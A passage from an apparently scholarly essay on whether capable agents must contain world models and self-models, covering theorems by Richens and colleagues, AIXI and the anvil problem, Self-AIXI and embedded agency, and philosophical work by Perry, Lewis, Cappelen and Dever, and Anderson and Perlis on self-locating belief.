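Researchers have long disputed how much an agent can achieve without a world model. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), Brooks thought all intelligent behaviour could come from agents that keep sensing and acting, without learning explicit representations of the world. The early Roomba's bump-and-turn routine fits that description. Richens and colleagues grant that agents trained without an explicit model have since become capable at many tasks, but they prove that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment.

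The agent chooses each action based on a goal and the history so far. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. The agent may be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth n it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent can see the environment's current state.

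The proof offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent has to press the button 100 times, and its first action commits it to one of two outcomes: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. If r is 10 and the door usually opens, a competent agent commits to "more than 10". If r is 95 and the door sometimes stays shut, it commits to "at most 95". If the agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 70, we can infer that the door opens about 70 percent of the time. Repeating this test for every state and action reconstructs the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

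If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the reconstructed value is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.9, a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.18/90), or about 0.045, so the reconstructed value lies between 0.855 and 0.945. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one gives the same accuracy if it is competent at goals up to depth 901. The bound is much less informative about rare events. With P = 0.01, and depth 101 and δ = 0.1 as before, the possible error is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might not know that the event can happen.

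Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, trained on random experience in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee, but the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals.

Agents that pursue only immediate goals are an exception. To open the door on the next step, an agent needs to know only which button is more likely to work, not whether the buttons work 90 and 10 percent of the time or 52 and 48. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices place no useful limit on the transition probabilities. Mittelstaedt's simpler fly, which reacts only to current image motion, is probably such an agent. The ant plans further ahead, but finding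 its way home is one task, and the theorem applies only to agents competent at many. Brooks's view therefore remains tenable for agents with immediate or narrow aims, including some very successful animals.

### Agents that cannot see everything

The proof by Richens and colleagues does not cover the hidden bit, because the agent never sees the bit directly. The proof also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, provided that δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could do well enough to qualify by tossing a coin between the two goals every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

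The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. On the test goals, an agent does best by choosing one of the two options and then wandering at random until it has visited the relevant state often enough. Only that choice requires knowledge. The goals also refer to true states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result fails for goals about observations, because an agent that observes the same thing everywhere could then be optimal while knowing nothing about the world behind what it sees. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

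In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) avoids the problem by testing the agent with bets on future observations. Suppose an agent has reset the bit and must bet on whether the next reading will be 1 if it holds. If it has read 1 twice, the chance of another 1 is 89 percent. If it has read 0 three times and then 1, the odds that the bit is 1 are 1 to 81, so the chance that the next reading is 1 is 11 percent. Both records end with a reading of 1, so an agent that remembers only the last reading has to bet the same way in both cases. However it bets, its chance of winning averages 44 percent below the best possible. Nayebi generalises this into a theorem that an agent whose average shortfall is small enough must distinguish two such records in memory.

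Even-money bets reveal only which outcome the agent considers more likely. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments in which the best bets are always the same although the probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities, the tester has to make the agent choose between each bet and lotteries with different chances of winning, and see where its choice switches.

Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. The same reasoning applies to self-models. An agent has to track a fact about itself if its success depends on that fact and the fact varies, as an ant's stride length does. The theorems give no reason to expect a self-model beyond that.

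### Whether the action input contains a self

The environment model takes actions as input, and every action belongs to some agent, so a critic of the separation claim could object that the model has included an agent from the start.

The objection fails in the hidden-bit example. "Hold" has the same effect whether the controller, another controller or a technician does it, and the model has no variable for who acted. It doesn't keep a record of the actions either. In the table of four records, the first contains one action and the third contains three, but the environment model puts them in the same state because they leave the same belief about the bit. An agent could store the model's state as one whole number, the count of 1s minus the count of 0s since the last reset. It would have to set the number back to zero whenever it reset the bit, but its wiring could do that without representing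 the agent. Such an agent would be a good candidate for the clear case that the separation claim needs, because its number is about the bit and its reliance on its own actions is only built-in dependence.

The objection is more serious for an agent with a body. An environment model that takes a vacuum cleaner's motor commands as input has to include its wheels, and usually its position as well. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) divide agent from environment in a similar way, and allow the environment's state to include the agent's position. They treat the boundary as the observer's choice. Once the observer has chosen, the environment and agent models are exactly distinct, but the mathematics doesn't require the boundary to be at the edge of the body. The formal result therefore separates the world from the agent's policy. If a self-model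 is a model of the agent's body or its place in the world, much of it may be on the environment's side of the boundary.

### Whether the world model is a part of the agent

The theorem about general agents raises a different doubt, because Richens and colleagues recover the world model from the agent's behaviour, and it might not exist as a distinct part of the agent. They accept this, and claim only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous lookup table listing the best action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would presumably not call it a world model, just as they would not call the tic-tac-toe table one.

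Virgo and colleagues show that an observer can attribute a model even to something as simple as a doorstop. They call an agent a good regulator if it and its environment can start in some set of acceptable joint states and never leave it. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that occur with it in that set. These beliefs change in a logically consistent way as the agent acts and receives input. By this theorem every good regulator has a model, including the doorstop. But the doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call its model trivial.

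The model that Richens and colleagues recover is more substantial than the doorstop's. It has to match the environment's probabilities, and an agent that did the same thing whatever its goal would fail the competence test. The doubt doesn't undermine the theorem, but it limits what the theorem can show about separation. An engineer can delete the dot from a vacuum cleaner's map because the dot and the walls are stored separately. In a general agent, knowledge of the world and dispositions to act may be so mixed that nobody could remove one and keep the other.

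The proof's only input is the agent's policy, so anyone with a complete model of how a competent general agent would act, for every goal, could work out a model of its environment. The reverse does not hold, because from a model of the environment and a goal one can work out what an ideal agent would do, but not where a particular agent falls short of the ideal.

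## AIXI: an ideal planner that leaves itself out of its world

Richens and colleagues proved that a competent general agent must have learned about its environment, but their proof doesn't require it to know about itself. AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an extreme case of an agent that models the world without modelling itself. It considers every world that a computer program could generate, and none of those worlds contains AIXI.

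### How AIXI chooses

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that works in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, such as moving a limb, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime.

AIXI's hypotheses about the world are programs that take its actions as input and produce observations and rewards as output. It starts with all such programs and discards any whose output conflicts with what it has received. Shorter programs get more weight. A program of 10 bits has a weight of 2^(−10), and one of 13 bits has 2^(−13), an eighth as much. If these were the only two left, AIXI would act as if the shorter one had a probability of 8/9. An action with a reward of 9 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one would have an expected reward of 8.

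In cycle k, AIXI chooses

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × W

where W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| aₖ, oₖ, rₖ | The action, observation and reward in cycle k |
| m | The last cycle of the agent's life |
| arg max(aₖ) | The action that makes everything to its right as large as possible |
| max(aₘ) | The value of the best action in cycle m |
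| Σ(oₖrₖ) | A sum over every observation and reward that might come next |
| [rₖ + … + rₘ] | The total reward from now on |
| q | A program, serving as a hypothesis about the world |
| U | A universal computer, which can run any program |
| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits |
| W | The combined weight of the programs that produce this particular sequence |

The choices and the sums alternate because AIXI receives each percept (an observation and its reward) before it chooses the next action.

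No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, because some programs run forever without producing their next output and no general method identifies all of them. Hutter calls AIXI limit-computable, which means that a computer could make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right action, though it could not detect when they had settled. Computers can run rough approximations of AIXI. One learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

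### The computer that no hypothesis contains

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating the player. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts such a player, called Alexei, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she acts on and is made of the same material. AIXI is a model of Alexei, and the study of agents in Emmy's position is called embedded agency.

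AIXI can't model itself as part of its world because it is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. A program that simulated a world containing a computer running AIXI would have to work out AIXI's choices, and no program can do that. Limiting the agent's resources doesn't remove the difficulty. A scaled-down version called AIXItl considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, but it has to run all of them, so it takes longer than the time limit for any one of them.

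AIXI can still learn about its body. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain and a reward that depends partly on its battery level and the condition of its parts. A program that predicted this reward well would probably track the battery, which would be self-representation. In the terms of Baltieri and colleagues, AIXI's hypotheses are all environment models, where the environment includes the robot's body and excludes only whatever chooses its actions.

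The later "max" terms in the formula represent AIXI's own future choices, and they assume that AIXI will always choose the best action available. No variable in AIXI tracks whether it will actually do so, so this is built-in dependence.

### The anvil

According to *Anvil Problem*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened, because it can't conceive of an outside event changing its own computations.

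Suppose AIXI's computer is in a robot's head and 100 cycles remain. Ordinary work gives a reward of 1 per cycle. Dropping an anvil on the head gives a single reward of 50 and crushes the computer. If AIXI has found that work always gives its reward, it predicts 50 for dropping the anvil and 1 for each of the 99 cycles afterwards, a total of 149. Working throughout would give 100, so AIXI drops the anvil and gets only 50.

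AIXI has hypotheses in which all reward stops after the blow. If their combined probability is p, dropping the anvil has an expected reward of 50 + 99(1 − p), which exceeds 100 whenever p is below about 0.495. A program that treats the anvil as an exception needs extra instructions. If these take 10 bits, the program has about a thousandth of the weight of the simpler one, so AIXI drops the anvil.

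AIXI usually recovers from a bad prediction by discarding the programs that made it. After the anvil falls on it, AIXI receives no more percepts, so it can't discard the programs that were wrong about the anvil.

Defenders of AIXI correctly reply that any learner can make a fatal mistake of this kind. Someone who understood their own brain perfectly but had no experience of heavy objects might make it too. But a person can also learn about heavy objects from other people's accidents, then infer that an anvil would stop them thinking. AIXI can make part of this inference, because it can learn that crushed cameras go dark and that its images come from one particular camera.

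The omission is clearer when the damage spares the robot's sensors. Suppose an action earns 50 but leaves the robot's processor choosing at random among 10 actions, only one of which earns a reward, of 1. Over the remaining 99 cycles the robot will earn 0.1 per cycle on average, bringing its total to 59.9. AIXI still expects 149, because its formula uses the best action in every later cycle.

### Death and warnings

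AIXI can allow for its own death without any model of its computer. Some of its programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of all the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

L = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

Here ν is the agent's model, h is the history so far, a is the action, and the sum is over all percepts e. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent with such a model behaves exactly as if it had probability L of entering a state where it receives zero reward forever.

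Whether 0 is a bad outcome depends on the alternatives. An agent that knows that working earns a reward of 1 per cycle and that a certain action is fatal will avoid that action. If its designers subtract 2 from every reward, working earns −1 and the agent prefers to die. The same subtraction would not change the behaviour of an agent whose probabilities always add up to 1.

Surviving also makes AIXI less cautious. If two programs start with equal weight and differ only in that one predicts no risk of death and the other a 10 percent risk in every cycle, the second gives 20 cycles of survival a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. After surviving 20 cycles, AIXI therefore favours the first by about 8 to 1. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the course it follows tends to 0, whatever the true risk is, though it may still expect to die if it leaves that course.

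According to *The Problem with AIXI*, Hutter suggests that a human watch the agent and control its reward. As the robot lifts the anvil, the trainer lowers the reward from 1 at the waist to 0.5 at the shoulder and 0 above the head. The shortest programs that fit these rewards will predict low reward for going further. The method works for dangers that a trainer can foresee and approach gradually. But AIXI remains certain that damage to its body will leave its memories intact, so it learns to avoid anvils much as a toddler learns to avoid electric sockets, without knowing why they are dangerous.

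*Anvil Problem* mentions, as another remedy, redefining how AIXI treats past actions that it wouldn't have chosen. Suppose engineers harmlessly disturb the processor, so that the arm moves left when AIXI's calculation selected right. On the natural definition, AIXI takes the record of its actions as given, like a player who picks up the controller after a friend has been playing badly, and it learns nothing about the disturbance. On the revised definition, it recalculates what it would have chosen in each past cycle. If its camera shows the arm doing something else, it can learn that interfering with a certain box makes its movements differ from its choices, and infer that crushing the box would make the mismatch permanent. This version models the link between its choices and its body, but it still cannot represent the box as making the choices.

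### A model that contains itself

An agent that modelled everything in its world would have to model its own model, including that model's account of itself, and so on without end. It could not store a full copy of its own memory, because a million-bit memory cannot hold a million-bit copy of itself and anything else.

Programmers deal with a similar puzzle by writing quines, programs that print their own text. An English equivalent is the instruction *Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who obeys it, taking "this" to mean the words in quotation marks, copies those words once as an instruction and once as a quotation, which reproduces the whole instruction. In the same way, a world model can refer to its own description instead of storing a second copy, and expand it only as far as a question requires. In principle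 this covers everything about the agent, but the agent never has room to expand the whole model, so it will be unable to answer some questions about itself.

A less demanding option is for the agent to treat itself as a black box and model only which inputs lead to which outputs. That is enough for many predictions, but such an agent could not use a scan of its own circuits.

Cartesian world models keep a fixed boundary between agent and environment, but they include the agent's internal states alongside its actions, its observations and the states of the environment. One rule describes how an action changes the environment, another gives the resulting observation, and a third describes how that observation changes the agent's internal state. Adding a fourth rule, which maps internal states to actions, lets the model represent how the agent decides. The agent can then plan around internal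 states in which it would decide badly, as a person who expects to give in to a craving might keep no cigarettes in the house.

The anvil doesn't fit easily into this scheme, because only an observation can change an internal state and nothing in the environment can change the rules. A designer would have to treat the anvil's blow as an observation that puts the agent into a broken state permanently.

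### An agent that predicts its own choices

In 2023 Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, dropped the assumption that the agent will always choose perfectly in future. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has AIXI's weighted mixture of possible environments, ξ, and a second mixture, ζ, of policies that it might itself be following. It treats its own past actions as evidence about which policy that is. After history h, it takes the action

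arg max(a) Q(h, a)

where Q is the expected reward, according to ξ, of taking action a and then behaving as ζ predicts. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

Suppose the agent walks down the same corridor every day. The door on the right gives a reward of 6. The door on the left leads to a room with two buttons, one giving 10 and the other nothing, and the agent knows which is which. AIXI assumes it will press the better button, so it goes left. If Self-AIXI starts out thinking it is equally likely to press either button, it values the left door at 5 and goes right. It would go left only if it put its chance of pressing the better button above 60 percent. It would press the better button every time, but it may never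 find out, because it never enters the room.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, but they have to assume that it doesn't misjudge the actions it passes over much more than the ones it takes. They think this is plausible in all but exotic cases. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls the assumptions unjustified and proposes that the agent occasionally act at random, which would sometimes take it through the left door. The paper proves that such an agent comes close to the best possible performance in the long run.

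Random exploration is a dangerous way for an agent to learn about itself when some of its actions can destroy it. If it acts at random in 1 percent of cycles and one of its 10 actions is fatal, it has a 63 percent chance of killing itself within 1,000 cycles.

Self-AIXI models its own future choices, but not the machine that makes them. Wyeth and Hutter note that it assumes its policy is independent of its environment, so learning about computers could not change its initial expectations about its own behaviour.

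### Agents inside their universe

Wyeth and Hutter remove this independence in an agent they call joint AIXI. Each of its hypotheses accounts for the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the agent treats its own actions as following the same laws as everything else. This can make even a trivial world hard to learn, such as one where the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that some sequences of actions, too irregular for any computer to generate, would keep joint AIXI from ever becoming reliably certain of that rule. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would choose such a sequence.

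If joint AIXI rescales its probabilities to add up to 1, it can learn any deterministic computable world. But rescaling also removes the shortfall in probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as death.

Another repair addresses the gap between AIXI and its hypotheses with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program is likely to output, even if the program consults the same oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some borderline questions at random. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used it to define a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include worlds containing agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, partly because a computer could approximate it. But it still assumes unlimited computing power, so they find it unclear how it would treat changes that improve its own intelligence.

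In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) place the agent's memory in the environment, where events can alter it. They show that in some such environments an agent must act truly at random to perform optimally. Wyeth and Hutter describe Orseau and Ring's most extreme model as one in which the whole agent is a collection of bits inside the computation that produces its universe. This model allows for an anvil destroying the agent, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful account of intelligence.

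The most developed proposal is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). Its agent's hypotheses are entire universes, including the way the agent learns. Each universe generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to prove that the true universe can be among these hypotheses. This agent could consider a universe in which its sensible choices end when the anvil falls, but it would need evidence about anvils to take that universe seriously.

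Meulemans and colleagues are mainly interested in what happens when agents meet. Suppose an agent and an identical copy each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that leaves itself out of its model reasons that defecting earns more points whatever the copy does. The embedded agent takes its own choice as evidence about the copy's. If it thinks the two choices will match with probability p, it expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting, so it cooperates when p is above 5/7.

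The agent can expect similarity without being told to. A universe with two similar agents takes a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents, because one description serves for both, and shorter programs start with more weight. Causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of a choice, still recommends defecting, since the agent's choice doesn't change what the copy does.

### Whether robust agency requires a self

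Some writers make a much stronger claim, that an agent can cope with a wide range of changing or hostile environments only if it actively maintains a self distinct from its surroundings. They point to bacteria, which use feedback to keep their internal chemistry steady and would die if they stopped. They also argue that an agent with opponents has to avoid being predictable, and that thinking uses resources, so the agent needs some way to judge when thinking is worthwhile.

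Some agents, like the bacterium, have to maintain themselves, but that isn't the same as modelling themselves. The bacterium's feedback may track a few chemical concentrations without needing a model of the bacterium. An agent that faces opponents doesn't always need a self-model either. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, however good at prediction. That player needs a source of randomness but no knowledge of its own habits.

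Limited thinking time is a better argument that an agent must model itself. AIXI never has to decide how long to think, because its definition gives it unlimited computing power. A chess program with 10 minutes left for 40 moves has an average of 15 seconds per move, and it will lose on time unless it tracks its own clock. But to do that, it only has to represent one number about itself.

AIXI is about as general as an agent could be, and it loses nothing by leaving itself out of its model as long as its hardware is safe, its choices take effect and nobody else's behaviour depends on what it is like. This suggests that generality alone does not create the need for a self-model. Supporters of the thesis expect that it does, though they accept that narrow systems such as the Go program AlphaGo can do without one. An agent needs a self-model when the world can damage it, block its choices or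 react to what it is like. Real agents nearly always face at least one of these conditions, so the thesis may be a fair generalisation about animals and robots even though it fails as a claim about all agents.

How much of a self-model an agent needs therefore depends on its task. It needs none to forecast the weather on a protected computer or to track the hidden bit. A robot that has to keep its battery charged needs to represent part of its body. An agent needs a model of the chooser when it has to protect its own processor from dangers that no trainer has warned it about, plan around its own lapses, or use its own choice as evidence about what a copy will do. Even a perfect model of the chooser may not be enough, because a robot that knows one of two identical computers is about to be crushed also has to know which one is its own.

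## A shopper who does not know that he is spilling the sugar

People can be in that robot's position too. John Perry, who imagined the Z-landers, once followed a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor, pushing his cart round and round a tall counter in search of the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker on each lap, but he never caught up with anyone. When he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, he stopped and straightened it. Perry (1979) asks in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* what he came to believe at that moment.

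### Why no description will do

The obvious answer is that he came to believe "I am making a mess". "I" is an indexical, a word like "here" or "now" whose reference depends on who says it, where and when. Perry replaces "I" with other terms for the same man to find out what the word contributes.

Suppose the shopper came to believe that John Perry was making a mess. This belief would explain his stopping only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings back the "I". A man who believed he was Charles de Gaulle could learn that John Perry was spilling sugar and keep following the trail.

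A fuller description doesn't help. If he believed that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi was making a mess, he would check his own cart only if he thought he was that philosopher. The description might not even fit him. If he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket but forgotten both, his belief that he was making a mess would still be true, but his belief that a bearded philosopher in a Safeway was making one would be false, so the two beliefs can't be the same.

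The shopper can have a belief about the man himself, without any description, and still not realise that he is that man. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter, in which the shopper sees a man with a torn sack and fails to recognise himself. He points at the reflection and says, truly, "He is making a mess." This belief is about the right man, but it makes him walk faster instead of stopping, so it is not the new belief he gains when he realises that he is spilling the sugar.

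Another possibility is that "I am making a mess" is true for some people and false for others, and that Perry came to believe it was true for Perry. But another shopper who had watched him could believe that too, and would have no reason to check his own cart.

All these attempts fail in the same way. Whatever name, description or gesture X stands for, the belief

X is making a mess

leads Perry to stop only if he also believes

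I am X.

More facts about X never supply that second belief.

Perry concludes that we have to separate what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, though each has a belief about a different person. That state normally leads them to check their own carts. Anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state. The same distinction applies to time. A professor who has known all morning that a meeting starts at noon gets up from his desk only when he comes to believe that it starts now.

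Perry is right about almost everything in the store, including the trail, the counter and the torn sack. He later learns that he is the shopper with the torn sack. But even before then he has a self-model, because he has to track his own position to steer a cart round a counter, and he knows that he is the one chasing. The case shows that an agent's world model can contain information about the agent without the agent recognising that the information is about itself.

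### Two gods who know every fact

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines an extreme case of this kind of ignorance, in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither god knows which of the two he is.

Lewis treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Suppose there were only 10 possible worlds, each with two gods. A god who knew nothing could be in any of 20 positions. If he learned every true proposition, he could rule out nine worlds and the 18 positions in them, leaving two. No proposition could distinguish those two, because a proposition is true or false of a whole world, and both positions are in the same world.

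Lewis argues that knowing which world they inhabit wouldn't tell the gods which mountain they are on. A critic might object that the gods are still missing a fact, since there could be another world exactly like theirs except that the two gods had changed places, and perhaps they don't know which of these worlds they inhabit. But a god could be certain that he was not in the swapped world and still not know which mountain he was on in his own.

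Lewis's solution is to treat believing something as ascribing a property to oneself. A god who found out where he lived would ascribe to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain, which he has and the other god lacks. Lewis extends this to every belief. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does.

Another of Perry's examples supports the proposal. A madman called Heimson believes that he is David Hume. Heimson's head could be in the same state as Hume's was in every way that matters to this belief, so Lewis thinks they believe the same thing. Yet Hume was right and Heimson is wrong. If they believed the same proposition, it would be true for both or false for both, since they belong to the same world. The proposal explains the difference because both men ascribe to themselves the property of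 being Hume, which only Hume has.

For beliefs about the world in general, Lewis's theory seems to require only built-in dependence. It does seem to contradict the separation claim, because if every belief ascribes a property to the believer, no agent can believe anything about the world without believing something about itself. But everyone in a world where the glue dissolves has the property of living in such a world, so ascribing it doesn't distinguish the believer from anyone else. And since agents can ascribe properties in this way only to themselves, nothing in the agent has to stand for the property's recipient, just as nothing in the Z-landers' thoughts about rain had to stand for Z-land.

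Lewis compares knowledge of this general kind to a map without a dot marking the map's own location. He thinks that leaving out the dot, unlike leaving out the railways, doesn't make the map misrepresent the countryside. A traveller just can't tell from the map where he is.

Each god has a complete model of the world but doesn't know which god in it he is. He does have a self-model of a sort, because that model includes a full account of him. It is less clear how he acts. A god who doesn't know whether he throws manna or thunderbolts can hardly decide to throw manna, unless an agent can act on a decision without knowing who it is.

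### Acting without a thought about oneself

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, argue that an agent can model the world without modelling itself. In their main example, someone is about to shoot François, who ducks under a table. On the usual explanation, François ducks because he believes that he himself is in danger. On Cappelen and Dever's explanation, François believes that someone is about to shoot François, wants this not to happen, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks. So he ducks, and none of these thoughts contains "I".

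Something still has to connect the thoughts to the right body. Cappelen and Dever suggest that each agent has an inventory of actions it can perform. An intention that matches an item in the inventory leads to action, and other intentions have no effect. "François ducks" is only in François's inventory. On the interpretation in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Inessential Indexical*, the agent doesn't have to know about the match to act on the intention. Such an agent in Perry's place could intend that John Perry straighten the sack, and then straighten it, without any thought about being John Perry.

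Cappelen and Dever present this as a way action could work, not as an account of how people act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency*, they accept that Perry stopped because of a thought about himself. They deny only that every action needs such a thought, so one good counterexample is enough for their argument.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects that François could have all three thoughts and still stay in his chair if he believed he was someone else, so the explanation would be incomplete. One reply uses Ruth Millikan's idea of an active self-name, from *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990). An active self-name is a name in a person's thinking for someone whose behaviour that person knows how to control directly. If "François" is François's active self-name, it is doubtful whether he could coherently believe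 that he isn't François.

Dilip Ninan raises a different problem. Suppose Anaïs is in the same room and has the same beliefs and desires about François. He ducks and she runs for help. The natural explanation is that only François believes he himself is François. Cappelen and Dever can say that "François ducks" is an action available only to him. Ninan points out that if we count actions this way, no two people could ever do the same thing. In the ordinary sense, both can duck, so the inventory doesn't explain why only one does.

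Ninan may be right about how we explain human behaviour, but the separation claim needs only a possible agent, and we can easily imagine a machine that works by inventory. A robot vacuum cleaner's software can turn only that machine's wheels, so a plan that refers to the machine by serial number will still move the right one. If Cappelen and Dever are right, an agent can both understand the world and act sensibly in it without self-identification. Its thoughts move the right body because of how it is built, which is another case of built-in dependence.

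### A robot that leaks oil

In *The roots of self-awareness*, Anderson and Perlis build on Millikan's idea by asking what a robot would need in order to discover that it was leaking oil and take itself in for repair. Their imaginary robot, JP-B4, follows the rules that anything leaking oil needs repair and that anything needing repair must go to the repair shop. To get a machine there, JP-B4 finds it, grabs it and tows it. If the sentence "I am leaking oil" enters its memory, it will search for a machine called "I" and probably report that it can't find one.

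The engineers can solve this by adding an exception to the program. If the name is "JP-B4", the robot drives to the repair shop. Otherwise, it finds the named machine and tows it. The sentence "JP-B4 is leaking oil" will now get the robot repaired, even though the sentence contains no indexical. The engineers could also program the robot to say "I am leaking oil" whenever its memory contains "JP-B4 is leaking oil". It would then use "I" correctly, but the word would play no part in sending it to the shop.

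Anderson and Perlis conclude that a token, meaning a symbol or description in the agent's thinking, represents an agent as itself if it meets three conditions:

- The agent uses the token to represent something.
- The token represents that same agent.
- Any action that the agent directs at whatever the token represents will in fact be directed at that agent.

Perry can think about "the only bearded philosopher in the market", and the description may well pick him out. But it fails the last condition, because intending to stop that philosopher would not make Perry stop. Anderson and Perlis mention patients with certain kinds of brain damage who, when asked to put cream on their faces, put it on their reflection in the mirror.

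The robot also has to store the right information under the right name. If it sees oil running down a metal torso, it has to work out whether the torso is its own. Its engineers could put the robot at the centre of the coordinates it uses to locate objects, and add a rule that the object containing the centre is JP-B4. That works for a fixed sensor, but less well for a camera that moves or an arm that is out of view. Sensors in the joints avoid this problem, as do the ant's leg organs, because they only measure the body they are in. The robot can therefore store all the joint readings under "JP-B4" without checking whose they are.

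On this account, self-identification is self-representation with the right connections to the agent's senses and actions. The account would support Ismael's more generous view of the vacuum cleaner. If the command "bring robot A to the dock" turns robot A's wheels, and robot A's sensors update robot A's dot, the dot seems to meet all three conditions. Someone who thinks representing something "as itself" requires more will probably reject the conditions.

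Anderson and Perlis also explain that an agent needs a token of this kind if it has to respond differently to the same information depending on whether the information concerns itself or something else. For example, JP-B4 has to drive itself to the shop but tow other robots there. A computer that only forecasts the weather never has to make this distinction, so their account does not refute the separation claim.

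It also leaves much of Perry's argument intact. Anderson and Perlis note that he meant only that indexicals seem essential for expressing certain thoughts, not that people need them to have thoughts about themselves. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still holds that some indexicals are essential in the sense he intended.

### Whether "we" could replace "I"

Even an agent that can identify itself may not need to know which individual it is. In *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, Roelofs imagines a couple, Alfie and Bettie, with implants that link their brains. Each can move the other's body as directly as their own, a relation Roelofs calls motor vulnerability. If Alfie's trousers catch fire and Bettie concludes "let's take these trousers off", Alfie's body takes them off. Bettie doesn't need to know whether she is Alfie or Bettie, because the conclusion has the same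 effect whichever of them reaches it.

To reason together in this way, the couple would also have to share their evidence automatically and be able to correct each other's beliefs directly. Roelofs thinks that brain implants could in principle make all this possible, and that the couple could then use the concept "we" for everything that other people use "I" for.

An example from Anderson and Perlis seems to count against this. They imagine a team of search-and-rescue robots with access to one another's perceptions and beliefs. One has to run from a train, while another has to keep still to avoid a tiger. Unless the robots know whose belief is whose, the first may stand on the track and the second may run. But Alfie and Bettie could cope with the same situation without using "I". They would need to know that the body near the train should run and the body near the tiger should keep still,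 but not which body belonged to the person doing the thinking.

Alfie and Bettie can do without the knowledge that Lewis's gods lacked, but they still represent themselves as a pair and distinguish "us" from everyone else. Roelofs also doesn't dispute that a rational agent may need some representation of itself that doesn't involve concepts. A dog can react to a fire on its body without having the concept "I", because its perception presents the fire as being on that body. Roelofs therefore gives the separation claim less support than Cappelen and Dever do, showing how an agent might do without one kind of self-identification but not how it might do without a self-model.

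### What a language model can read about itself

Lewis discusses another of Perry's characters, an amnesiac called Rudolf Lingens who is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads his own biography and a detailed description of the library. But however much he reads, he can't work out that he is the man in the biography, or that he is on the sixth floor, without also using what he sees around him.

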